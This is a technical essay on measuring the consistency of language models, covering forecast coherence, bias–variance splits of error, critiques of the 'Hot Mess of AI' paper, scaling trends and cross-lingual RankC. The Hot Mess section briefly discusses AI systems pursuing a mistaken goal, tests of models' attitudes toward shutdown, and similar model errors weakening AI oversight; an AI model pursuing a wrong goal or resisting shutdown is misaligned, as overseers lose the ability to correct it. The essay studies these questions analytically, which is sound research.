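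Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent works in the same way each time. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. On GAIA, the frequency score ranges from 0.71 to 0.90 and the order score from 0.53 to 0.79. They describe agents as consistent in what they do but not in when they do it. The two scores use different measures of distance, so the size of the gap between them means little. Both are also conditional measures because they compare only successful runs, so a weak agent's score comes from the few tasks it solved more than once.

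A separate score measures variation in cost, time and other resources. The lowest value on GAIA, 0.54, means that the standard deviation across runs was about 62% of the mean, averaged over the types of resource. The paper's appendix restricts this score to successful runs, but the *Methodology* page includes failures. Including failures can make the score depend on accuracy, because an agent that stops early on some runs and finishes others will have uneven costs even if all its successful runs cost the same.

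## Split the error of forecasts and numerical answers

Most of the measures so far treat two answers as either matching or not. When the answers are probabilities or other numbers, we can measure how far they are from each other and from the truth in the same units, so we can calculate how much of a model's total error is inconsistency. For logically related forecasts, the inconsistent part is the error we would remove by making the forecasts obey the rules of probability. For repeated answers to one question, it is the error we would remove by averaging the answers.

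### The part of the error that incoherence guarantees

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 0.5 therefore scores 0.25. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce every forecast in the set. Coherent forecasts for an event and its negation, for example, must sum to 1.

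Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. These sum to 1.2, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4.

| Summed squared error | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Reduction | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The coherent pair is better by 0.02 in both cases, so the forecaster could have made this improvement without knowing what would happen. The reduction equals the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.1² + 0.1². In general, for forecasts a and b of an event and its negation,

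summed squared error = (a + b − 1)²/2 + summed squared error of the nearest coherent pair.

The first term is the incoherent part of the error, and computing it requires no answer key.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; published 2009) proves a much more general result. For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever happens, and no other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. The result holds for any continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by stating what they believe. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that condition optimal.

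When the rule is an inequality, moving to the nearest coherent forecast lowers the error by at least the squared distance between the two forecasts. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08. Moving to it lowers the summed error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

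The result is no reason to prefer coherent forecasters to incoherent ones in general. A forecaster who assigns 0.5 to every event and every negation is coherent but has a summed error of 0.5 on each pair. Suppose another forecaster assigns 0.9 to events that happen nine times in ten and 0.2 to their negations. This forecaster is incoherent but has an average summed error of only 0.19, of which incoherence contributes 0.005.

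### How much accuracy a repair can buy

The guarantee also covers only the total error of a group of forecasts. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the correct probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it less accurate. The total squared distance from the correct probabilities still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the error in the second forecast shrinks by more than the repair adds to the first.

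Their results for GPT-5.1 with web search show how large the incoherent part can be. The table applies the formula for negations to their published averages from before and after their trained model revised the forecasts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on a question and its negation | 0.328 | 0.279 |
| Incoherent part | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Remaining error | 0.305 | 0.276 |

Incoherence made up only 7% of the original error. Removing most of it accounted for 42% of the improvement, and the rest came from forecasts that were more accurate even after each pair was made coherent.

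Moving all the forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%, compared with 9.3% for the model trained with a penalty for incoherence. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model without the penalty, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, which is not significantly different. But violations fell by only about 37% to 52%, compared with 83% to 86% with the penalty. The penalty therefore made the forecasts more consistent without making them detectably more accurate.

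Paleka and colleagues found something similar when they built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and then adjusts the answers to fit one another. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Squared distance gives a gap of 10 percentage points the same weight anywhere on the scale. Paleka and colleagues argue against this because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%. They propose two other measures.

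Their arbitrage measure treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event and its negation, it equals

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.604 and 0.396 and earns 0.043 whichever outcome occurs. This adjustment is the earlier repair with a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one.

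The frequentist measure allows for noise. It imagines a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world n times and reports how often the event occurs. Such a forecaster would be slightly incoherent by chance, with more noise near 50% than near 0 or 1. The measure divides the violation by the noise expected at those forecasts:

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. For 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.29. Multiplying this by √n, where n is the number of simulations, gives the number of standard deviations. The violation would therefore be unremarkable after 10 simulations (0.9) but hard to explain as chance after 100 (2.9). The noise is assumed to be largest in the middle of the scale. This is plausible, since *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that repeated judgments by language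 models also vary most there. But the researchers choose how much noise to tolerate rather than estimating how much a particular model varies.

A third option is to measure the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the forecaster's prices, provided the prices don't move. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends this measure for testing and training language models because a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that it is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. He also warns that coherence is not enough for good behavior, since a model's beliefs can be coherent but terrible.

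The measures don't always agree on which contradiction is worse:

| Forecasts for an event and its negation | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent part of squared error | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Arbitrage | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Profit per dollar staked | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Paleka and colleagues count a violation as a failure if it is at least as large as the one in the first column. By the arbitrage measure, the 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation tests built from questions on prediction sites.

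Percentage changes in these measures aren't comparable either. For small violations of the negation and paraphrase rules, arbitrage is about half the square of the frequentist measure, so it falls by a larger percentage when violations shrink. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after Qwen3-8B was trained to forecast by reinforcement learning, paraphrase violations fell by 33% on the arbitrage measure and 17% on the frequentist one. If every violation had shrunk by 17%, its square would have shrunk by 31%, so the two results show nearly the same improvement. Over all ten rules, violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure and 4% on the frequentist one, and consistency on negations got worse.

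### Whether incoherence predicts error

Averaged over their ten rules, Paleka and colleagues' frequentist measure of violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.85 on questions from prediction sites and 0.66 on questions written from news articles. The arbitrage measure correlated at 0.62 and 0.49, and models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38. Both measures of violations therefore predicted forecasting accuracy somewhat better than MMLU did, although the sample of forecasters was small and excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

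Some rules may predict accuracy better because a forecaster can't satisfy them by hedging. A constant forecast of 0.5 passes seven of the ten rules, including those for negations and paraphrases. It fails the two rules that multiply conditional probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the rule that the probability of "A or B" equals that of A plus that of "B but not A". On questions from news articles, arbitrage scores correlated most strongly with the Brier score for these three rules (0.63 to 0.75). On questions from prediction sites, the two conditional rules again had the highest correlations, but the third rule's was among the lowest, at 0.20.

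How researchers ask the questions matters too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checks the probabilities models give to the possible outcomes of a single event and reports excellent consistency for most models. This may be an easier test than asking about related events in separate conversations, where a model can't see its other answers.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on questions with known correct probabilities, asking related questions in separate conversations. In one type of question, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In other conversations, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful or careless. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.5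 that it is true if the source is careless, then to be consistent it should give the claim a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Potash measures the gap between this figure and the model's direct answer in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| | Average gap | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
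| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 are about equally accurate, but GLM's average gap is twice as large, and the difference is statistically significant. Gemini has the same gap as GLM but much larger errors. At least on these questions, then, models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in coherence, and vice versa.

Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Potash notes that this is partly arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed the sum of the errors in the direct and calculated answers.

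### Bias and variance

When a model answers the same question several times, its squared error splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = (average answer − truth)² + average of (answer − average answer)².

The first part is bias squared and the second is variance. Suppose a bridge is 100 meters long and a model estimates 104, 110 and 116 meters. Its average answer is 110, so bias squared is 10² = 100. The variance is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24, and the two add up to the mean squared error, 124. Averaging many such answers would remove the variance but leave the estimate 10 meters too high.

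Variance is the part of the error that comes from inconsistency. With few runs, the formula underestimates variance and overestimates bias squared. To correct this, researchers should divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs minus one, then subtract the resulting increase in variance from bias squared. They also need to put errors on a common scale, such as a percentage of the true value, before combining questions. Otherwise the error in one estimate of a country's population will outweigh the errors in a thousand estimates about bridges.

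The same method can separate noise from lasting contradictions in forecasts. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their original forecaster, which should remove 90% of the random variation. The squared violation of the negation rule fell by 76%, which implies that about 85% of it was noise. For questions that split an event into several exclusive outcomes, it fell by only 21%, which implies that about 24% was noise and that most of the contradictions among those outcomes would remain however many runs were averaged.

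Potash separates the two by asking each question in three wordings. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but the estimated lasting part of that gap is 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. The 95% intervals overlap (0 to 0.25 and 0.10 to 0.40), so the difference is suggestive at best.

### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to study how the failures of AI systems change as the systems improve. They want to know whether a highly capable system would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by acting erratically, which would appear as variance. Their measure is

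error-incoherence = variance summed over questions / error summed over questions.

It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

A share can rise while the amount falls:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bias squared | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total error | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Variance as a share of error | 20% | 33% |

The answers now vary only a fifth as much, but error-incoherence has risen because bias fell even faster. Variance's share of the error indicates whether a given failure would probably disappear on another try, while the amount of variance measures how erratic the model is.

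For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues treat each answer as a list of probabilities for the options. If a model simply picks one option, the Brier version of their measure reduces to quantities from earlier sections. Variance is the share of pairs with different answers, and error is twice the error rate, so

error-incoherence = (1 − answer agreement) / (2 × error rate).

Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's errors that we can prove from its disagreements. If we count the two wordings in the running example as two runs, error-incoherence is 0.40/1.00 = 40% for the small model and 0.13/0.20 = 65% for the large model. The large model has the higher error-incoherence even though it changes its answer about a third as often.

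Hägele and colleagues say that the measure allows comparisons across error levels. But for pass/fail results, such as software tests, it equals

accuracy × (1 − ICC),

where ICC is the intraclass correlation. If the ICC stays the same, a more accurate model automatically has more error-incoherence. Scored only as right or wrong, the small model has an accuracy of 50% and an ICC of 0.60, which gives 20%. The large model has 90% and 0.44, which gives 50%. With the small model's ICC, the large model would still have scored 36%, so about half of the increase comes from accuracy alone.

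### Results by reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about the model's attitudes toward matters such as being shut down. For multiple-choice questions, their main version of error-incoherence uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared penalty of the Brier version. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time on a single question and the same wrong option otherwise, error-incoherence is 60% in the Brier version and almost 100% in the logarithmic one. Hägele and colleagues report that the overall patterns were similar in both.

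Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. They also compared answers to the same question, because questions with long reasoning are usually harder. Answers with longer reasoning than the median for that question had substantially higher error-incoherence than shorter ones but similar accuracy, so the automatic effect of accuracy can't explain the difference. It can't explain the trend across questions either, because accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, which by itself would tend to lower error-incoherence.

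*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make several look plausible. The pattern would then reflect the questions more than the models. This would weaken the claim that long reasoning makes models erratic, though the finding would be just as useful for predicting which answers will vary.

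Raising the reasoning limit that a user can set slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Averaging five answers from the first model in the earlier table would cut its variance from 0.05 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 20% to 5%. The second model has the same variance and an error-incoherence of 33%.

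Potash found no relationship between reasoning length and the gaps in his models' probabilities, whether he compared models or rewordings of one question. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, and three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Potash measured whether different judgments fit together, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the error is variance, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Hägele and colleagues' finding about reasoning length may not extend to other kinds of consistency.

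The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, though they call the rise noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The rise therefore resembles the pattern in the table above, and higher accuracy may explain some of it.

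The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions is more surprising, because higher accuracy would tend to raise it. One possible cause is mistakes in the answer key, which Hägele and colleagues assume don't exist. The measure would count these mistakes as bias, and they make up more of a model's apparent errors as the model improves.

Two other experiments linked size or intelligence to incoherence. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. In the other, an earlier survey, some people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the survey defined coherence as how well a single goal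 explains behavior, rather than by variance as a share of error.

### Objections to the measure

RobertM argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that the paper emphasized the experiments in which larger models were more incoherent, although incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. He also objects to the paper's definition of incoherence, under which a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it rarely errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

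One of the paper's authors replied that the measure describes what errors are like, not how many there are, and that a model with tiny, scattered errors is safer than one whose errors all point the same way. Another agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". This summarizes their results fairly, and the measure is defensible under the narrower name.

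Interpreting bias on these tasks is a harder problem because, as RobertM points out, bias from a lack of ability is not the same as a tendency to pursue a bad goal. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it probably just has the chemistry wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved little mismatch between what developers rewarded and what they wanted, so the results are only weak evidence about how a system with a bad goal would fail.

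Variance also has several sources. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. On GPQA and MMLU, it also combines two kinds of inconsistency that are usually measured separately. Hägele and colleagues gave each question ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set. Differences among the three answers show how much the model varies when the prompt stays the same, and any further differences between sets show how much it depends on the prompt. The same 30 answers could therefore be used to estimate each separately.

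## Test whether a scaling trend survives a change of measure

Consistency can seem to rise or fall with model size, depending on how researchers measure it. The counts for the two invented models would support several incompatible conclusions.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | What an author could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 60% | 87% | Larger models are more consistent |
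| Right on both wordings | 40% | 85% | Consistency more than doubles with scale |
| Error consistency | 0.60 | 0.44 | After correcting for accuracy, larger models are less consistent |
| Odds ratio | 16 | 17 | Scale makes almost no difference |

These claims all report the data accurately. The first two mostly reflect the rise in accuracy from 50% to 90%. The last two both adjust for accuracy, and they conflict less than they seem to. The large model would have been right on both wordings for 864 questions if error consistency had stayed at 0.60, and for 849 if the odds ratio had stayed at 16. The actual number is 850, so the choice between "less consistent" and "equally consistent" depends on about 14 questions in 1,000.

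### Scores that need every answer right

Counting only the questions a model gets "right on every variant" can make a steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model has the same chance p of answering any question correctly, and its answers to five variants are independent. It then gets all five right on p⁵ of the questions. As accuracy rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points, this share goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, so the last step adds 26 points, compared with 5 for the first.

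The answers to different wordings are as unrelated at 90% accuracy as at 50%, and error consistency between any two wordings is zero throughout. Yet on a plot against model size, consistency would seem to take off once models reached a certain scale. Where it seems to take off also depends on the number of wordings. With ten, the score is still below 3% at 70% accuracy and reaches 35% at 90%.

Researchers had a similar argument over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and described performance that stays near random up to a critical scale and then climbs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps might come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, all-or-nothing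 scores such as exact match jump, while the probability a model assigns to the right text improves smoothly. Exact match requires every piece of the answer to be right, just as the all-variants score requires every variant to be.

Later work found that a smoother metric doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored partly trained models on two knowledge tests, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score as well as accuracy. All three improved sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a score also needs to be interpreted against a baseline that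 is meaningful for the task.

The same holds for consistency. If a jump in the all-variants score disappears when researchers compare variants in pairs, the scoring rule produced it; otherwise, they need another explanation.

### Mistakes that grow more alike

Some scaling claims already correct for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. This concerns agreement between different models, not between one model's answers to different wordings, but it raises the same measurement questions.

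The paper used the recorded answers of 130 models to 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and to 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. It divided the models into five bands by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA (the form of kappa that counts different mistakes as disagreement) over its pairings with models from other developers in the same band. Staying within a band is sensible because the maximum possible kappa is lower when two models differ in accuracy.

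CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each and give noisier results. The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because their developers had used similar tuning data. In the running example, kappa fell as accuracy rose, but the opposite trend here shows that this doesn't happen automatically.

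Question difficulty could produce such a rise even if models were not becoming more alike. Two models that guess among ten options on every question have an accuracy of 10% and an expected CAPA of zero. Now suppose two stronger models, also with nothing in common, answer the easy half of the test with 90% accuracy but still guess on the hard half. Their expected CAPA is 0.25. By comparison, pairs of models from different developers had CAPA values between 0.01 and 0.17 in the paper's side experiment with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. If the two stronger models then reached 90% accuracy on the hard half too, their expected CAPA would return to zero, so difficulty alone would make CAPA rise and then fall.

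The paper's appendix tests for an effect of difficulty by sorting questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. But these averages combine all the accuracy bands, so they don't show whether CAPA still rises with capability among equally hard questions. Plotting the trend separately for each level of difficulty would test this more directly. Results from Jo and colleagues also suggest that difficulty matters more than the appendix implies.

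The appendix also repeats the analysis with other measures:

- CAPA computed from chosen answers alone rose with capability.
- A version of CAPA that compares all the models in a band at once also rose, though it kept models from the same family, which may be alike for other reasons.
- Error consistency rose too.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two models' probabilities are, varied widely and showed no clear trend.

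The paper's main text calls the trends under alternative measures consistent, which overlooks the last result. The measures that rose all assume that unrelated models place their right answers at random, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption. CAPA based on probabilities can rise simply because models become more confident in the same choices. That doesn't explain the whole trend, though, because CAPA based on chosen answers also rose, and it doesn't depend on confidence.

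### RankC and the answer key

Some researchers try to separate consistency from accuracy by leaving the answer key out of the formula. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed RankC for this purpose. They gave models the same factual question in two languages, with about ten candidate answers, and ranked the candidates by the probability that the model gave them. For a question with N candidates, the score is

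w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + ... + w_N P_N,

where P_j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights fall steeply:

w_j = e⁻ʲ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + ... + e⁻ᴺ).

RankC is the average score over all questions. In the paper's worked example, a model has to name the original language of *The Godfather*. Asked in English, it ranks Italian first, English second and Russian third. Asked in Spanish, it swaps English and Russian. The score for this question is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88, although the first choice is wrong in both languages.

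With ten candidates, the first choice carries 63% of the weight, so Qi and colleagues conclude that a model with the same first choice in both languages must score at least 0.63. The true minimum is about 0.79, because a shared first choice also counts toward the top two, the top three and so on. A model gets this minimum when the two languages rank the other nine candidates in opposite order. If the first choices differ, the score can't exceed 0.37. Two random rankings score 0.16 on average.

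RankC therefore mostly measures answer agreement, and accuracy limits it in the same way. If a model ranks the right answer to a question first in both languages, it scores at least 0.79 on that question, even though the formula never uses the answer key. If a model is 90% accurate in each language, its first choices must match on at least 80% of questions, so its RankC must be at least 0.63.

A baseline shows how accuracy alone can affect a scaling trend in RankC. Suppose a model ranks the right answer first with probability p in each of two languages, and the rankings are otherwise random and unrelated. Its expected RankC is about 0.18 when p is 25%, 0.29 when p is 50%, and 0.69 when p is 90%. Raising accuracy therefore increases RankC much more near the top of the scale than near the bottom.

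Qi and colleagues tested the effect of size on BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. They concluded that larger models were more accurate in most languages but not more consistent across them. The table compares their averages over 17 languages with the baseline, which is approximate because it assumes that each model is equally accurate in every language.

| BLOOM model (parameters) | Accuracy | RankC | Baseline | RankC minus baseline |
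|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 21.1% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 6.3 |
| 1.1 billion | 22.9% | 23.9% | 17.2% | 6.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 24.8% | 24.8% | 17.6% | 7.2 |
| 3 billion | 26.0% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 7.3 |
| 7.1 billion | 27.8% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 7.9 |

RankC and accuracy both rise at every step. RankC gains 3.2 points over the whole range, and accuracy alone would account for about half of that. The remaining gain is small for a model nearly 13 times as large, so Qi and colleagues are right that size did little for consistency here. But this doesn't show that RankC is independent of accuracy, because all five models are in the range where accuracy barely affects the baseline. Across all nine models in the paper, including some from other families, average RankC and average accuracy correlate at 0.98.

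Qi and colleagues present another comparison as evidence that consistency is independent of accuracy. BLOOMZ-3B, an instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter model, was 2.1 points less accurate than the original, while its RankC was only 0.9 points lower. But both scores fell, and we would expect RankC to fall by less at such low accuracy.

RankC was meant to improve on an older measure, overlap, which is the number of questions a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. Accuracy affects overlap even more directly than it affects RankC. Two unrelated sets of answers overlap by about 11% if both are 20% accurate, and by about 82% if both are 90% accurate. The small and large invented models score 67% and 89%. Qi and colleagues compared the two measures on three models. RankC picked out nearly all the language pairs with above-average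 overlap, plus seven in which one language had low accuracy. They did not report how overlap changed with model size, so the paper doesn't show whether it would have given a different trend from RankC.

### Training for consistency across languages

Researchers still use RankC, mainly to judge training methods. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced direct consistency optimization, which trains a model to prefer the same answers in every language without indicating which answers are right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with others on several tests. The table gives the gains in percentage points after training on all languages together. BMLAMA is the set of factual questions used to test BLOOM, and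 MMMLU is a translated four-option knowledge test.

| | RankC, BMLAMA | Accuracy, BMLAMA | RankC, MMMLU | Accuracy, MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +15.6 | +15.0 | +8.9 | +2.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | +20.4 | +19.6 | +11.6 | +0.8 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +12.9 | +12.6 | +9.0 | +0.9 |

On BMLAMA, accuracy and RankC rose by similar amounts, and the baseline suggests that higher accuracy explains only part of the RankC gain. For Qwen2.5, higher accuracy would account for roughly 8 of the 15.6 points RankC gained on BMLAMA, but only one or two of the 8.9 points on MMMLU. On both tests, the training seems to have made the model more consistent than higher accuracy alone would. The evidence from MMMLU is stronger because accuracy hardly changed there.

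RankC scores from different tests aren't comparable. Before training, Qwen2.5 scored 66% on MMMLU and 39% on BMLAMA, but random rankings average 38% with MMMLU's four candidates and 16% with BMLAMA's ten. Much of the difference could come from the number of candidates and the model's higher accuracy on MMMLU.

Liu and colleagues also report a difference in consistency that accuracy can't explain. On MMMLU, before any consistency training, Aya-Expanse-8B was less accurate than the larger Qwen2.5-14B in English (59.8% against 72.5%) and in other languages (52.9% against 58.1%), but its consistency score was higher (72.2% against 68.6%). Aya's developers built it specifically for multilingual use, which may matter more here than size.

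### Studies that disagree about accuracy

Researchers also disagree about whether more accurate models are more consistent. Lunardi and colleagues found opposite trends among smaller and larger models. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) found no clear relationship between accuracy and consistency on medical questions and called the two independent. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion with older models, but also found that larger models tended to be more consistent.

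The first two correlations below are published, and the others follow from the published scores.

| | Models and tests | Accuracy range | Correlation of consistency with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues, smaller models | about 25 models, six tests | 22–92% | −0.51 |
| Lunardi and colleagues, larger models | about 9 models, six tests | 61–95% | 0.79 |
| Hariprasad, all results | 5 models, three tests | 2–65% | 0.73 |
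| Hariprasad, without one failed test | 5 models, three tests | 30–65% | −0.18 |
| Hariprasad, instruction-tuned models | 4 models, three tests | 33–65% | −0.47 |
| Raj and colleagues, accuracy by shared words | 8 models, one test | 28–44 (score) | −0.47 |
| Raj and colleagues, accuracy by a trained scorer | 8 models, one test | 38–49 (score) | −0.77 |

In Hariprasad's data, a single result turns a weak negative correlation between accuracy and consistency into a strong positive one. She asked each model 200 questions from each of three medical tests, in five styles that ranged from formal to role-play, and measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The result comes from Meditron-7B, which its developers had trained on medical texts but not to follow instructions. It gave no valid answer 99% of the time on one test, and scored 2% for accuracy and 0.01 for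 consistency.

The result also depends on how researchers score a failure to answer. Hariprasad evidently didn't count repeated invalid answers as agreement, so a model that almost never answered got nearly the lowest possible consistency. Faghih and colleagues did count repeated refusals as consistent, so a model that kept refusing could score near the top of their scale.

Models that always give the same answer can lower the correlation between accuracy and consistency. If the six weakest models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues always picked the same option number, as their nearly identical accuracies suggest, then about a quarter of the data points for smaller models combined low accuracy with perfect consistency. Those points alone could produce much of the negative correlation. Lunardi and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can recalculate the correlation without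 those six models.

The range of accuracy in each study probably explains much of the remaining disagreement between them. On four-option questions, the agreement expected between unrelated answers rises by about 7 points as accuracy goes from 33% to 50%, but by about 27 points as it goes from 75% to 92%. Studies should therefore find little connection between accuracy and consistency in weak models and a close one in strong models. Lunardi and colleagues' larger models are mostly in the steep, high-accuracy part of this curve, while Hariprasad's are in the flat part. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' tests covered both parts, which helps explain why accuracy predicted consistency so closely there.

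There can still be real differences between models on the flat part of the curve. Gemma 2, the smallest model in Hariprasad's study, was the most consistent on all three tests and the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models. It gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and 77 of those answers were wrong. It was right on 39% of the questions it answered consistently and 41% of the rest, so its consistency did not indicate whether an answer was right. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have acquired stable tendencies, such as a preference for certain option positions, from the larger model that Google used to train it.

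The results from Raj and colleagues depend heavily on how they measured accuracy. They tested eight models, from OPT-125M to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They scored accuracy by comparing free-text answers with reference answers, once by counting shared words and once with a model trained to judge similarity. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.47 with the first method and −0.77 with the second. With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so only the second is significant.

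Raj and colleagues also measured the correlation between accuracy and their entropy-based measure of consistency across the questions that text-davinci-003 answered. It was 0.11 when they compared answers by shared words and 0.44 when they used the trained scorer. Together with the correlations across models, these values suggest that more consistent models tended to be less accurate on this test, while text-davinci-003 tended to be somewhat more accurate on questions it answered more consistently. These correlations are poor evidence that accuracy and consistency are independent.

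The choice of test may explain why consistency and accuracy were negatively related across models. On TruthfulQA, larger OPT models gave more consistent but less truthful answers. The drop in truthfulness fits earlier findings that larger models repeat more human misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it however the question is worded, so a test built around misconceptions may reverse a relationship that would hold for ordinary facts.

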